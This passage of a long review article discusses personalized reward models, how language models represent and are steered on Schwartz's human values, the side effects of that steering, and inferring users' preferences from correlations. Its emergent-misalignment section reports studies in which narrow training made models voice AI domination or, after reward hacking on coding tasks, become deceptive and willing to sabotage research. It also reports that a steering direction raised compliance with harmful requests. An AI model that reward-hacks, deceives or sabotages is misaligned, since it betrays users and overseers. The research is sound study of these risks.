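Luo and colleagues pooled about 550,000 comparisons without tracking who made them. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred answer's to get a list of differences, *z*. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and made each direction a separate scoring function, or head. This produces one head for every number in the embedding, so the thousands of heads don't show how many dimensions people's preferences have.

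The directions also depend very little on what people chose. Principal component analysis works from the average of

$$z z^\top$$

If a person had picked the other answer, *z* would become −*z* and this product would stay the same. People's choices affect the directions only through a preliminary step that subtracts the average difference, and through any preference data used to train the embedding model. The heads therefore mostly describe how chatbot answers vary, and the method uses people's choices later to set each head's weight.

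The first head had the highest overall accuracy of any single head. It scored 73.5% on two benchmarks with the smaller of two reward models, while an ordinary model with a single score got 73.3% and 71.4%. The first head probably captures general quality, on which most raters agree. Other heads were better at particular categories. One had 96% accuracy on humor, compared with 69% for the ordinary model.

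Luo and colleagues also adapted the weights to categories such as humor and scientific rigor, using five examples of each. Average accuracy with the smaller model rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But using 100 random directions instead of the principal ones raised it to 84.8%, which is 72% of that gain, so most of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from. The test also used categories in place of users, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts a new person's choices.

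The weights for humor and storytelling correlated at about .87, and those for scientific rigor and storytelling at −.35. The first correlation shows that similar heads are useful for judging humor and storytelling. Neither correlation shows whether people who want one quality also want the other, which would require data on individuals.

Vodrahalli and colleagues started from 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. They asked GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 different labels. After merging similar labels, they kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the choices. Clarity was the most common, at 48%, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

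According to their abstract, these categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. Elsewhere in the paper, the 89% is a share of the labels or of the dataset, and the counts in its tables add up to only 62% of the labels. None of these is a share of variance in the statistical sense. The analysis doesn't take into account who made each choice, so it can't measure how individuals differ. Some categories also overlap, since an accurate answer is often a clear one, so the 21 categories may represent fewer than 21 independent dimensions.

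To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of answers, told them which answer most people preferred and asked why. The participants chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8%. The reasons are therefore plausible, but the participants were explaining other people's choices, so the reasons they chose may not be the real ones.

### What a model can do without knowing the user

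Developers usually compare a personalized reward model with one that treats everyone alike. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes how they often take a majority vote among raters before training the shared model, which removes differences between people. Even so, a shared model can predict many choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One answer named Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct, and a model could predict that choice without knowing the person's values.

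In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. Human reviewers gave both answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's requirements they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

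The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, without any information about the user. Models fine-tuned on personal preference data, including PAL and VPL, were right 49% to 68% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the success of models that ignore the user to an overlap between what one person wants and what people want in general. The reviewers also rated the right answers slightly higher on general quality, which may have helped. Gemini may also have benefited from judging its own writing.

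This benchmark gives reason to doubt PAL and VPL, but it doesn't test reward factorization. It didn't include PReF or LoRe, and it has only one question per user, so there is no record of choices from which to estimate a user's weights. General reward models got worse when they received a user's past questions. They recovered, and often beat their original performance, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted from this particular answer. Some of what people want may therefore depend too much on the question for a few fixed weights to capture.

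### Unstable preferences

No method can predict a preference that changes each time someone asks about it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the chatbot, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

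Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 large differences between ratings of identical text. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected an opinion the person had formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The ratings clearly differ even if one disputes these classifications.

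People's inconsistency limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose each choice matches a person's true preference with the same probability, and 20% of choices flip when the person sees the pair again. A model that predicted every true preference correctly would then match only 89% of the recorded choices. PRISM's 20% figure is for ratings, not choices, so this is only an illustration.

Noise can also look like an extra dimension. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful the same prompts were, an overlap that PReF lacks. Inconsistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. A factorization of this data might find an axis from strict to permissive that partly reflects how carefully or consistently people answered.

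### Style or values

Most dimensions in these studies concern style. All seven attributes in PReF's simulated dataset describe how an answer sounds, and none corresponds directly to any of Schwartz's values. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for each choice, so their categories were bound to favor style. Their data also consists largely of technical questions, where values rarely matter. Diversity is probably the closest of their 21 categories to a value, since it includes acknowledging different perspectives and resembles the tolerance part of universalism.

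Some style dimensions may not be preferences that people would endorse. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with an answer's length, and less strongly with its tone and with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Some of PReF's six base functions for PRISM might represent values, since the prompts were controversial and the profiles described people's beliefs. But Shenfeld and colleagues labeled the base functions only for the simulated attributes, so it is unclear what these six represent.

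Personalizing style can be useful without any knowledge of values. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a small model trained to pick the candidate answer closest to what a user would have written. On one dataset, using only a summary of the user's history, it matched methods such as PReF and LoRe, which need labeled choices from each user. But the paper measured success by how many words the answer shared with the user's own text. An assistant could write a perfect letter in Marta's voice without knowing whether she wants the harvest festival to move.

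None of these projects gave users a value questionnaire, so they can't show whether the learned weights correspond to measured value profiles. PRISM comes closest because its participants described their values in their own words. Researchers could test this directly by asking such people to fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire and checking whether their weights predict their scores. They should use all the weights together, since the individual base functions have no fixed meaning. They should also check whether the weights predict values better than a person's taste in length and tone does.

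Such a study would need many people, because weights based on a few choices are noisy. Suppose the best combination of weights has a true correlation of .4 with tradition, the weights have a reliability of .3, and the questionnaire has a reliability of .57. The observed correlation would be only

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.57} \approx 0.17$$

With 1,500 people, the standard error would be about .03, so even this weak correlation would be easy to detect. The choice of answer pairs matters as much as the number of people. To test whether Marta's choices express her attachment to tradition, researchers could offer her two toasts of the same length and formality, one built around her family's customs and the other around a new way to celebrate.

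## What happens to a language model's other values when one is changed

A model's values here are the values that its answers favor. Training or steering a chatbot to respect tradition may also change how it handles novelty, safety or kindness. If the model's values relate to each other as human values do, a company could use Schwartz's circle to predict these side effects.

### Models that answer value questionnaires

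Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to six language models, including early versions of GPT-4 and Gemini. Each model filled it in 300 times under each of five prompts. The researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs and drew a map from the correlations. They then used Procrustes analysis to compare it with a map based on Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. This method shifts, rotates and rescales one map to match the other as closely as possible, then scores the remaining misfit from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

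| What the prompt added to the questionnaire | Misfit with the human map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A short character sketch that the model had written | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| One value to emphasize | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Two unrelated maps of 19 values would have an average misfit of about 0.92, so the worst result in the top row is no better than chance. But the plain questionnaire was a poor test, because the models gave nearly the same answers in every run and correlations can only be measured when answers vary. Similarly, asking one villager the same questions 300 times wouldn't show how values correlate across the village.

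The last row uses what Rozen and colleagues call value anchoring. The prompt tells the model to answer as a person who, for example, obeys all rules and laws. The model then scores the value in the prompt highest, and scores other values lower the farther they are from it on the circle. In all but one of the models, the scores follow a smooth wave around the circle. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the models must have learned in training which other values usually go with it. If anchoring had raised only that value, every pair of values would have correlated equally and there would have been no circle.

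In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used a similar method with seven models and more than five million questions. In each prompt, they asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values. The resulting value maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to the human map, where 1 means identical and unrelated maps of ten values score about 0.17. The match improved slightly when some of the simulated people had no dominant value, as is true of up to 53% of real people.

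They also checked whether values predicted behavior in the models the same way as in people. For each questionnaire, they correlated the models' value-behavior correlations with the human ones. The average correlation between the two sets was .78 for a game about giving to charity, but only .39 for a scale of everyday helpfulness.

Nearly all the differences between simulated people come from ten prompts, each repeated 100 times, so the population consists of about ten types, and the five million questions are weaker evidence than they seem. As with the maps of human values, a good match also doesn't show how large the correlations are.

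These studies are good evidence that language models represent how human values are related, but a model could represent those relationships without having the values itself. To find out what happens when a developer changes the model itself, researchers have to examine its activations or behavior after the change.

### Do value directions form a circle?

Steering relies on directions in a model's activations. Researchers usually compare the directions for different values using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

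In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of texts, with someone acting for a value in one and against it in the other. Their first attempt with the value of security went wrong because the positive texts were full of words like "digital" and "financial", so they kept the setting the same within each pair. They then used a simple classifier to find the direction that best separated the two kinds of text.

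In Llama-2-7b-chat, values within each of Schwartz's four groups had similar directions, but so did security and self-direction, which conflict in people. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models don't replicate the human value system. The directions may instead be similar because, like people's raw ratings, they share something unrelated to any particular value, such as a character acting on a conviction. Jin and colleagues didn't subtract what all ten directions have in common before comparing them.

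In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected models' responses to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritize a value. For each value, they found one direction from the instructed responses and another from the uninstructed ones, then extracted what the two had in common. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions, compared with the 22% expected if the directions were unrelated.

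So the directions really do have few dimensions, but they don't form much of a circle. Han and colleagues measured how well their arrangement fits Schwartz's, with 1 as a perfect fit:

| Model | Ten values | Ten random directions | Four groups | Four groups, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .294 | .231 | .707 | .558 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .244 | .239 | .595 | .532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .254 | .247 | .643 | .532 |

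The two large dimensions aren't clearly Schwartz's two axes. Han and colleagues call the alignment of the four groups strong, but any four points fit a square fairly well after rotation and rescaling, and random directions already score above .5. For the ten values, only the first model does noticeably better than random directions.

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), Yipeng Kang and colleagues studied how values influence one another rather than how similar they are. They inferred a causal graph of these influences from models' answers in various roles and from changes to the models' internal features. The graphs differed from those for humans, and steering guided by a model's own graph had fewer side effects. A developer may therefore do better to measure how values interact in a particular model than to assume that the human pattern applies.

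### Twenty values and seven ways to steer

The strongest evidence that values form a circle inside language models comes from *Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026). They used Schwartz's 19 narrower values plus objectivity, which they placed between tolerance and independence of thought. Their dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a neutral answer. Most of the examples come from a collection of arguments that people had labeled with the values behind them.

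They sampled 200 examples per value, found a direction for each value, and subtracted the average of all 20 directions. They then compared the cosine similarity of every pair with what an evenly spaced circle predicts:

$$T_{ab} = \cos(18^\circ \times \text{steps between } a \text{ and } b)$$

The similarity should be .95 between neighboring values, 0 between values five steps apart, and −1 between opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues tested seven steering methods on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and on a version of it further trained to follow instructions. The fit in the table is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the steered base model chose the answer expressing the target value.

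| Method | Fit, base model | Fit, instruction-tuned model | Gain on the target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Activation Steering | .51 | .33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | .46 | .24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | .40 | .20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | .27 | .21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | .12 | −.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | .11 | .06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | .03 | −.06 | 5.5 |
| Activations without steering | .22 | .13 | none |

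The first four methods start from the differences in the model's activations between the two kinds of answers. Contrastive Activation Addition, for instance, averages these differences. The next three search for a change that makes the model pick the right answer more often. Many changes can do that, including some that have little to do with how the model represents the value, so OPT raises the target value about as much as the best methods even though its directions show almost no trace of the circle.

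Instruction tuning weakened the fit for every method. Larger models tended to fit better. With Contrastive Activation Addition, the fit rose from .25 to .46 as the Qwen3.5 base models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor, since the much larger Gemma-4-31B scored only .38.

Even at the best fit, a correlation of .51, the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity between pairs. The reported p-value, below one in ten trillion, is also far too small, because it treats the 190 pairs of values as independent observations although they come from only 20 directions. An error in the direction for tradition, for example, affects all 19 of its pairs. Shuffling the names of the values many times would give a better test, and a correlation of .51 would very likely remain significant.

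Overlapping labels are a more serious problem. The collection's 9,324 arguments yielded 25,517 examples, so the average argument appears under nearly three values. People probably gave the same argument neighboring labels more often than opposing ones. The directions for neighboring values would then be similar partly because they come from the same texts.

Abootorabi and colleagues checked whether overlapping labels had inflated the fit by using a new sample in which about half the examples had a single label. The fit of Sparse Activation Steering fell from .51 to .31, and that of Contrastive Activation Addition from .46 to .32. They point out that the fit of the unsteered activations also fell, from .22 to .12, which suggests that the drops came from other differences in the sample. But overlapping labels would inflate the fit of the unsteered activations too, so their drop doesn't rule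 out overlap as the cause. Some of the circular structure remains in the new sample, and a sample in which no values share arguments would show how much of it doesn't depend on overlap.

The results held up better in two other checks, staying similar with entirely new examples and after another model reworded every question and answer. The rewording matters because people wrote most of the value-expressing answers and a language model wrote the neutral ones, so a direction could otherwise have captured the difference between human and machine prose.

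### The transfer matrix

Similar directions may still affect behavior differently, so Abootorabi and colleagues also steered the model toward each value and tested it on the other 19. They reported the results in a 20-by-20 table, where each entry is the change in how often the model chose the answer expressing value *b* when steered toward value *a*.

Some directions raise nearly every value, and some values are easy to raise with almost any direction. To remove both effects, the researchers centered the table twice. In the usual form of this calculation, each entry becomes

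$$T'_{ab} = T_{ab} - \text{average of row } a - \text{average of column } b + \text{average of the whole table}$$

They then checked whether the centered entries were positive for neighboring values and negative for opposing ones. The first four methods in the table above broadly followed this pattern on the Qwen base model and on Llama-3.1-8B. The other three showed almost no pattern on Qwen, and on Llama they tended to raise opposing values more than neighboring ones.

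Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering "suppresses" opposing values, but the centered table can't show this. If steering toward tradition raises stimulation by 2 points, and the averages for the row, the column and the whole table are all 5, the centered entry is 2 − 5 − 5 + 5 = −3, even though the model now favors stimulation more than before. As with people's value ratings, centering can give a negative number to a value that rose less than the others. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot steered toward tradition will discourage new ideas needs the uncentered figure.

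The contrast between the two kinds of method is also less clear on Llama. On Qwen, most methods raised the target value by similar amounts. On Llama, three of the first four raised it by 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the other three raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5. Weak steering has weak side effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. The individual entries are also noisy, because 200 examples per value leave only 20 for testing.

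Across the seven methods and two models, how well a method's directions fit the circle correlated at .84 with how well its side effects fit it. The gain on the target value correlated with the fit of the side effects almost as strongly, at .78, and with only 14 observations that difference means little. Still, methods with nearly equal gains on Qwen had very different side effects, which testing only the target value would have missed.

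### Counting every side effect as a cost

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) defines a "tax" as the extent to which values move together when someone changes one of them, whether or not the movement seems desirable.

Chen and Shen generated 264 everyday scenes covering 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, which gives 29,568 cases. The models under study rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention. Chen and Shen converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1, flipped the sign for actions that go against a value, and averaged the results to get a score for each of Schwartz's ten values.

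Each value then has a change in score for every scene. The coupling between two values, *R*, is the rank correlation between their changes across scenes. If the model becomes more favorable to security in the same scenes where it becomes less favorable to stimulation, the coupling is negative. The tax for the whole system combines all the couplings:

$$\text{tax} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u \ne w} R_{uw}^2}$$

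The sum has to leave out each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1 and would push the tax above 1. Because this leaves 90 entries, the typical coupling is a third of the tax.

Chen and Shen first put two, four or eight examples of decisions that favored security or went against power, hedonism or stimulation into the prompts of four models. The tax was between 0.09 and 0.15, so the typical correlation between the changes in two values was only 0.03 to 0.05. At 0.05, the change in one value accounts for 0.25% of the variance in the change in another. If these figures are right, the values changed almost independently of one another from scene to scene.

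Chance alone could produce couplings of this size, and Chen and Shen give no chance baseline. If each of the roughly 80 scenes in their test set counts as one observation, unrelated values would have a typical correlation of about 0.11 and a tax of 0.34, which is higher than any tax they report. If each of the 9,002 test cases counts separately, the tax expected by chance is only about 0.03.

The tax also hardly depended on whether the intervention worked. Eight examples against hedonism moved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.83 in the intended direction, with a tax of 0.13. Four examples against stimulation moved GPT-4o-mini by 0.18 in the wrong direction, also with a tax of 0.13. If the tax came from changing a value, it should have been much larger for the first intervention. Separating the effect of an intervention from the model's ordinary inconsistency would require repeating the measurement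 after adding examples unrelated to values.

A more basic problem is that couplings miss side effects that are the same in every scene. If steering toward security lowered stimulation by exactly 0.3 in every scene, the coupling would not reflect this large side effect, because stimulation wouldn't vary along with security across scenes. Chen and Shen define a separate measure of the average change in each value, but their main results are about the couplings.

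They also trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the results at six points during training against power.

| Method | Gain on the target value | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.08 to 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
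| Direct preference optimization | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

Neither fine-tuning nor preference optimization was better for every value. Chen and Shen write that fine-tuning achieved higher gains, but in their figures for power, preference optimization changed the target more, with slightly more co-movement. For stimulation, fine-tuning had the larger average gain (0.25 compared with 0.08) at almost the same tax. For security, both methods moved the model in the wrong direction on average.

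Chen and Shen say the couplings recover Schwartz's circle. They point out that the values with the highest tax lie near each other, and name conformity, tradition and security as frequent examples. This is weak support, because three values picked at random from ten would be adjacent on the circle one time in twelve. A better test would check whether neighboring values have positive couplings and opposing values have negative ones.

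One of Chen and Shen's examples contradicts the circle. In a scenario set at a crowded health fair, a model first said it would guide families to services and watch their children. After it was prompted against power, it said it would avoid directing anyone and let families manage on their own. Power is opposite concern for others on the circle, so a person who cares less about power should be somewhat more helpful. The model seems to have treated all forms of taking charge as power. Chen and Shen picked this case because the change was large, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

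### When a side effect is welcome

Abootorabi and colleagues count it as a success if steering a model toward one value also shifts its other values as the circle predicts, while Chen and Shen would consider the same shifts a drawback. Which view is right depends on what the model is for.

A researcher who uses a model to simulate a population wants the model's values to vary together as they do in people. If a simulated voter becomes more attached to tradition, her other answers should change too, or she will not resemble real voters. A bank that makes its chatbot more cautious about fraud does not need this pattern. People who value security tend to care less about novelty, but the bank would probably not want its chatbot to become less interested in customers' new business ideas as a result.

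For the bank, Chen and Shen's view seems better, although predictable side effects are easier to handle than random ones. If steering toward security always lowers stimulation by a known amount, the bank can correct for it or decide not to steer. With OPT, it would have to test every other value separately.

Steering a model toward a value can also change its behavior. Han and colleagues tested their steering directions on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tracks harmful choices. Steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both. This matches the opposition between self-enhancement values such as power and self-transcendence values such as benevolence. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model associates benevolence with being good and power with being bad.

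### Side effects common to every value

Some side effects depend little on which value a developer picks. Han and colleagues found one by subtracting each value's uninstructed direction from its instructed one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of .476. Instructing the model to prioritize tradition therefore changes it in partly the same way as instructing it to prioritize pleasure.

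They suspected that this common part is a general readiness to follow instructions. They tested this by combining harmful requests with system prompts that encouraged the model to comply, and steering along the common direction. On one benchmark, the share of requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with under at least one of nine prompts rose from 27% to 89%. Steering with a direction taken from instructed responses could therefore make a chatbot easier to misuse, whatever value the direction is supposed to promote.

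Steering can also damage a model's abilities. When Jin and colleagues applied their method to every input, Llama-2-7b-chat's average score on four unrelated subjects of a multiple-choice exam fell from .476 to .272, close to the .25 expected from guessing. When they added a filter that applies steering only to questions involving the target value, the score was .455.

Training on values has a similar general effect. *From Values to Opinions* (Dongjun Kang and colleagues, 2023) showed that models fine-tuned to answer like people with particular value profiles are better at predicting people's opinions and behavior. But *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on value profiles were more prone to harmful behavior than models without fine-tuning, though only slightly riskier on standard safety tests than models fine-tuned on other material.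 Most of the added risk on those tests therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself. The rest may depend on the values, since the 2025 paper also found that particular values were associated with particular kinds of harm.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

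In a control experiment, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it to teach a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the misalignment. Training on the original examples seems to teach the model to act like the sort of assistant that would write flawed code unasked.

Later work looked for the cause inside the models. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) extracted a direction from the activations of one misaligned model. Removing it from the activations of other models, including some trained on different harmful data, greatly reduced their misaligned behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified several internal features that contribute to misalignment, the strongest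 of which was active in text by or about morally questionable characters. OpenAI's later work on helpful-assistant features, mentioned earlier, found that features for the normal assistant are also involved in misalignment. On this account, bad training strengthens a morally questionable character that the model had already learned from its training data and weakens the normal assistant character.

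Models trained on one bad habit apparently learn a whole character because general misalignment is simpler for them to learn than misalignment on one subject. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues could train models to give bad advice only on a single subject, such as medicine, if they penalized changes in the models' behavior on everything else. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fit the examples with a smaller change to the model and was more stable.

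*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) found the same effect in a more realistic setting. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this, even though they still cheated. As with the computer security class, the effect on a model's other values depended on what the trained behavior implied about its character.

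Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one thing can change its behavior on many others, but it is much weaker evidence for a structure among values. A single direction from good to bad, or from a helpful character to a harmful one, would be enough to explain it. The model wouldn't need to represent tradition as close to conformity or opposed to stimulation.

The two ideas are hard to tell apart because they often make the same predictions. A misaligned model that seeks power and doesn't care about people has moved along Schwartz's axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement, but it has also become worse overall. Most studies of emergent misalignment score answers only as aligned or misaligned, which can't separate the two ideas. The two ideas could also both be true. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of their 20 directions before they looked for a circle,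 which would have removed any "good" that every value's direction contained equally.

To separate these explanations, a developer could train a model on a value that is neither good nor bad, for example with holiday advice that always recommends the customary choice. A second copy of the model would get the same amount of training on cooking questions. If the first copy then gave more weight to rules and less to excitement than the second in conversations unrelated to holidays, a direction from good to bad would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the scores before any centering would show whether the weight the model gave to excitement had actually fallen.

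## Fitting an AI system to a person whose values are correlated or opposed

An assistant can ask a new user a few questions and infer the rest of their preferences from which preferences usually go together. These inferences will be wrong when the user's preferences don't follow the usual pattern.

### Inferring a profile from a few answers

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CAPE, which first learns from many complete profiles how people's preferences about AI answers correlate. It then asks each new user five questions, choosing each one based on the user's earlier replies, and predicts their preferences on 15 criteria, ten of which it never asked about. In one example, CAPE asks two users how much they want a conversational tone, then asks the one who wants it about humor and the one who doesn't about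 formal definitions.

The table shows how well the resulting answers suited simulated users. A generic answer scores 0%, and an answer based on the user's full profile scores 100%.

| Type of problem | Average profile for everyone, no questions | Questioning learned by reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Mathematics | 74.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| Social situations | 82.1% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
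| Common sense | 72.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% |

The abstract compares CAPE's average of 80.8% with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. The first column, which averages 75.5%, is a more informative comparison. Asking five questions closed only about a fifth of the gap between treating everyone alike and knowing everything about them.

Most of that benefit came from the correlations. When the researchers removed them, further questions barely improved on the average profile. But each user cared about only two to four criteria, so most direct questions were about something the user had no opinion on. That makes correlations look more useful than they would be for Schwartz's values, where every answer is informative. The criteria also mostly concern how an answer is presented. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a similar early benefit for investment advice, again with simulated users.

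### When the guess is wrong

Suppose that tradition and self-direction correlate at −.4 and that Marta is two standard deviations above average on tradition. The best guess puts her −.4 × 2, or 0.8 standard deviations below average, on self-direction. People like her still vary around that guess, with a standard deviation of √(1 − .4²), or .92. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of them who are above average on self-direction is

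$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.8}{0.92}\right) \approx 0.19$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. About one such user in five is therefore on the opposite side of the average from where the assistant expects. Among people only one standard deviation above average on tradition, it is one in three.

Direct answers correct the guess, but slowly. Suppose Marta is one of the exceptions, half a standard deviation above average on self-direction, and that each answer she gives about it contains noise with the same variance as the value itself. The assistant weighs its first guess against her answers according to how uncertain each is. After *n* answers that average *ȳ*, its estimate is

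$$\frac{-0.8/0.84 + n\,\bar{y}}{1/0.84 + n}$$

Here 0.84 is the variance left over after the first guess. If her answers average exactly 0.5, the estimates are:

| Answers about self-direction | Estimate using the correlation | Estimate ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The assistant needs two answers from her just to bring its estimate of her back to average, and even after eight she would be better off with an assistant that didn't use correlations. The correlation helps for most people as traditional as she is, but it makes the assistant worse for the minority who combine values that rarely go together.

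The assistant may also never ask Marta about self-direction. After it learns about her attachment to tradition, it is less uncertain about how much she values self-direction (a variance of .84) than about a value unrelated to tradition (a variance of 1). If it always asks about the value it is least sure of, it will ask about the unrelated one first. And if it offers her only the familiar hotel and the customary toast, her choices can't show that she would have liked something else.

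A correlation learned in another population makes this worse. Suppose the assistant learned a correlation of −.4 between tradition and self-direction in one country, but the two values correlate at +.2 in Marta's. People as traditional as she is would then average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on self-direction, and about two-thirds of them would be above average. The assistant would still predict 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, just as confidently. Its guesses would be 1.2 standard deviations too low on average, an error large enough to detect by asking twenty of these people directly.

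### Guessing from age, education and region

Many systems guess a user's values from demographic facts instead of from the user's other values. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents answered 55 questions, with and without a short profile of each person. The profile raised the average correlation between predicted and actual answers by .03 to .27 for five of the seven models.

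Zhong and colleagues then checked whether a model's predictions for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. If the predictions varied as much as people's answers do, this would happen for about half of people. It happened for 83% of people with Qwen2.5-72B and 81% with GPT-5.1, a pattern the researchers call stereotyping.

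A high score on this measure shows how little we can infer about an individual from the profile, not that the model reasons badly. A perfect forecaster who knew only someone's age, education and region would give everybody their group's typical answers and score close to 100%, because best guesses from weak evidence are always more alike than the people they describe. The harm comes when an assistant treats its guess about a person as knowledge.

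A low score isn't necessarily good either. When the researchers replaced the profile with a simulated conversation containing the same kind of information, GPT-5.1's score fell from 81% to 32%. But its predictions became less accurate than they were with no information about the person, so some of the apparent individuality was probably error.

How a model learns about someone's background also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six kinds of cue, such as a name or an explicit statement, and found that the choice of cue can change conclusions about bias. Models also invent details about users. In an example from *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model told a user that his apartment had "a modern and functional design" because he was a software engineer.

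### Training one model for opposed values

So far the only problem has been inferring what one person wants. A developer who trains a single model for many people or many values has to combine objectives that may conflict.

Take a travel chatbot trained on the ratings of two customers. One scores each suggestion *x* by how customary it is, *c*(*x*), and the other by how far it departs from custom, −*c*(*x*). With equal weights, the combined reward is

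$$\tfrac{1}{2}c(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}c(x) = 0$$

Every suggestion gets the same score, so training can't favor any of them. If the first customer gets 70% of the weight, the reward is 0.4*c*(*x*) and the chatbot becomes moderately traditional. This leaves the second customer worse off than if the company hadn't trained the chatbot.

Averaging two separately trained models has the same problem. Suppose training on each value shifts the starting model's parameters by the same distance, and the shifts are small enough that their effects add. If the cosine similarity between the two shifts is ρ, the averaged model keeps (1 + ρ)/2 of the gain each specialized model made on its own value. Adding the shifts without halving them gives 1 + ρ times that gain.

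| Similarity between the two shifts | Gain kept by averaging | Gain kept by adding |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| −.4 | 30% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| .5 | 75% | 150% |

Exact opposites cancel either way, and the averaged model satisfies neither customer. Compatible values reinforce each other, which is transfer of the useful kind.

Developers have three main ways to handle several values:

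- weighted objectives: combine the rewards with chosen weights and train a model on the result
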